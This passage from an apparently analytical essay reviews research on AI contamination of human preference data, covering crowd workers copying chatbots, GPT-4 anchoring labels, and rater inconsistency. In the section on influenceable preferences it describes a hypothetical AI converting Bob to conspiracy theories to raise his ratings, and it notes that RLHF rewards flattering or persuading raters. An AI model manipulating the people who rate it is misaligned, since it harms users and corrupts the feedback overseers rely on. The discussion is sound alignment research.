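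The newest and most direct estimate comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to records of the studies they had completed on Prolific. Of these users, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it contributed to only 1.0% of their 712,930 submissions. That rate did not detectably rise over more than three years. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

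The true rate could be higher, because the researchers saw only ChatGPT use and about three-quarters of the participants regularly used another AI service. It could be lower for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 1% of raters in the example above copied, A's share of the votes would fall only slightly, from 70% to 69.3%.

Other findings are less reassuring for preference learning. More than half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions visibly prohibiting AI. If a few people do most of the copying, one of them could have a large effect on the results from a small panel of raters. AI companies often use small groups of contractors, but none of these studies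 examined them.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online had noticed AI-written ones. This higher figure is compatible with a rate of 1%, because a researcher needs to see only a few AI-written answers among thousands to be counted. Six of the 44 said they had left these answers in their data without treating them differently.

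Chatbots can also complete whole surveys by themselves. Prolific's own study concluded that this is not yet a serious problem, but Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) quotes a critic, the political scientist Sean Westwood, who notes that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and hasn't let outsiders examine its detection tool. Sehgal and colleagues' estimate doesn't depend on that tool.

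Secret copying may be a smaller problem than AI help that developers provide on purpose. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community discussions with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. In the main experiment, on discussions about Covid-19 vaccines, the group's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people worked alone and by 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's labels first. People who saw GPT-4's labels were no faster, but they felt more confident.

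The researchers then used the labels to grade GPT-4, as a company might. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The number of quotations labeled as showing someone basing a vaccine decision on data rose from 4 without assistance to 19 with it. GPT-4 may have been right about some of those, since the themes are open to interpretation. But nobody could use the assisted labels to check, because they largely reflected GPT-4's own interpretations.

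### Preferences that the AI can change

The copying example treats people's reflective preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI can change them. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. An AI that tries to maximise the total of Bob's ratings will therefore convert him, because the total becomes positive with the third theory. Bob ends up satisfied with an outcome that would have appalled him at the start.

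It is then unclear which of Bob's preferences the AI should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find problems with all of them. Six are enough to show the difficulty:

| Whose preferences the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converting him pays off |
| Bob's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if he ends up approving |
| Bob's at the start | The AI holds him to views he might sensibly outgrow |
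| Those he would have had without the AI | The AI can't help him improve on them |
| Those of an ideal Bob | Somebody has to decide which Bob is ideal |
| Every Bob he could become, all of whom must prefer the result to the AI doing nothing | Often the AI can do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that we can't always determine from the mathematics alone whether the original or the later Bob should decide, because the answer depends on whether the influence was legitimate. The original Bob may seem the obvious choice here, but the same numbers could fit a man who hates his first piano lessons and comes to love playing, and many people would then side with the later Bob. The paper's examples are deliberately simple and show only that these problems can arise, not how often.

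They compare ordinary RLHF to serving Bob's preferences at the end, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An AI can then earn a higher rating by flattering or persuading the rater as well as by answering better. This fits the finding that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations with a high potential to distort their beliefs or choices. Reflection could offer some protection, because a person who asks how she came to want something may notice that a chatbot talked her into it, but she is less likely to ask if she lets the chatbot do her thinking.

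### Other ways to learn what people want

A simple remedy for copying is to collect people's judgments before they see any AI help. Without the unassisted group in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, nobody would have known how far GPT-4 had moved the labels. But each person took part in only one condition, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who answer first would keep their answers after seeing the AI's.

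People's first judgments can also differ from the ones they reach after thinking. If 70% of people would prefer A on reflection but only 45% do at first glance, first judgments give the wrong ranking even when no AI is involved. Blocking AI also doesn't make people think. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question, and at least 27% may still have used AI.

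Developers could ask raters for their reasons as well as their choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a model that learns only the preferences will lack a basis for applying them to new cases. If a rater prefers a reply because it is honest about money, that reason is a better guide to the next case than a bare vote for A. But raters can also get their reasons from an AI. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the answers they suspected of being AI-written covered a median of four themes, compared with one for the others. A developer who gave extra weight to well-reasoned ratings could end up favouring those copied from an AI.

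The time someone takes is no better as a sign of how much they thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI should learn more from decisions people made after longer deliberation. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to assume that people who copy AI answers finish quickly.

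Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly propose that an AI should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects agree on, instead of treating preferences as the target. They point out that raters usually judge whether a reply meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, and not whether it is what they personally want. A good assistant, for example, stays uncertain about what a person wants, admits when two options are too different to rank, and doesn't manipulate her. The norm against manipulation helps with Bob because it would rule out converting him even if the later Bob would be grateful.

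The proposal still relies on human judgment. People have to negotiate the norms, and they may consult chatbots as they do. Raters then have to show the AI what "helpful" means in thousands of cases, and copying would distort what they teach it as much as it distorts preferences. One advantage of norms is that people can debate them slowly and in public, whereas a rater makes each comparison alone and often in a hurry.

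Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to draw out people's values through conversation. A chatbot asks participants what they would pay attention to in a difficult situation, such as advising a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It keeps asking questions until it can write a short card describing the value behind each participant's answer. An answer of "pro-choice" might lead to a card about helping the girl make her own decision without pushing an agenda. Participants then compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation.

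In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% felt that the process represented them well, and the same share thought the result was fair even if other participants didn't vote for their value as the wisest. Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. If they were right, the chatbot prompted reflection instead of replacing it.

But the chatbot also wrote the cards. High approval may mean that people recognised their own values in a fluent description, or that they accepted an AI's answer to a question they had never settled. Researchers could test this by taking a random sample of cards, adding something the person never expressed to each, and counting how many people object. They could also have two different models interview similar groups and see whether the same values rank highest.

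### How much human reflection these methods need

All of this may make unaided human judgment sound better than it is. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who had judged the same thing more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

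Some of this inconsistency is probably carelessness, though Ghafouri and colleagues say it persists among raters who pass attention checks. The errors also don't simply cancel out, because more inconsistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings could be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If people often have no settled opinion, an AI that influences their ratings may displace less of their own thinking than the copying example suggests.

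Still, consistency is a poor test of raters once they can use AI. If an assistant gave the same verdict every time, a rater who copied it would look very reliable. A filter for consistency would keep that rater and discard one who was honestly unsure.

AI can also supply reasons that people have missed. In the essay experiment on water contamination, the chatbot did this for participants who got access to it late. A rater who has considered more reasons may come closer to the judgment she would reach on reflection. The experiments above can't show whether this happens, because none measured what people would have preferred after careful thought. To find out, researchers could give some raters several days and opposing arguments from different sources, then check whether quick ratings made with AI or without it came closer to those raters' conclusions.

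The strongest reason not to worry applies to the idealised schemes, which may need good reflection to exist only in records or in a model of how people reason. If developers had detailed records of many people thinking carefully, an AI might learn from them how reflection changes people's minds and predict what others would conclude. The public could then reflect less without making the predictions worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a modest version, in which an AI infers what people would want if they thought harder.

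But a calculator's answers are easier to check than an AI's predictions about what people would value. If an AI predicts that people would, on reflection, accept a policy they now oppose, the obvious test is to have some of them reflect on it. That requires people who can still reflect without borrowing the AI's conclusion. Old records of people's views can't fully replace them, because new questions arise and people sometimes change their values for good reasons. An AI that relied only on those records would treat everyone like the Bob who can't outgrow his first opinions.

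A fairly small group might be enough to test the AI's predictions. Developers could recruit a random sample of the public each year, have them deliberate without AI, and compare their conclusions with the predictions. But the rest of the public would also need a reason to accept the predictions. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the people an AI affects should be able to recognise and endorse the values behind it. People who have stopped thinking about questions about values could still approve, but their approval would be weak evidence that the AI had understood them.
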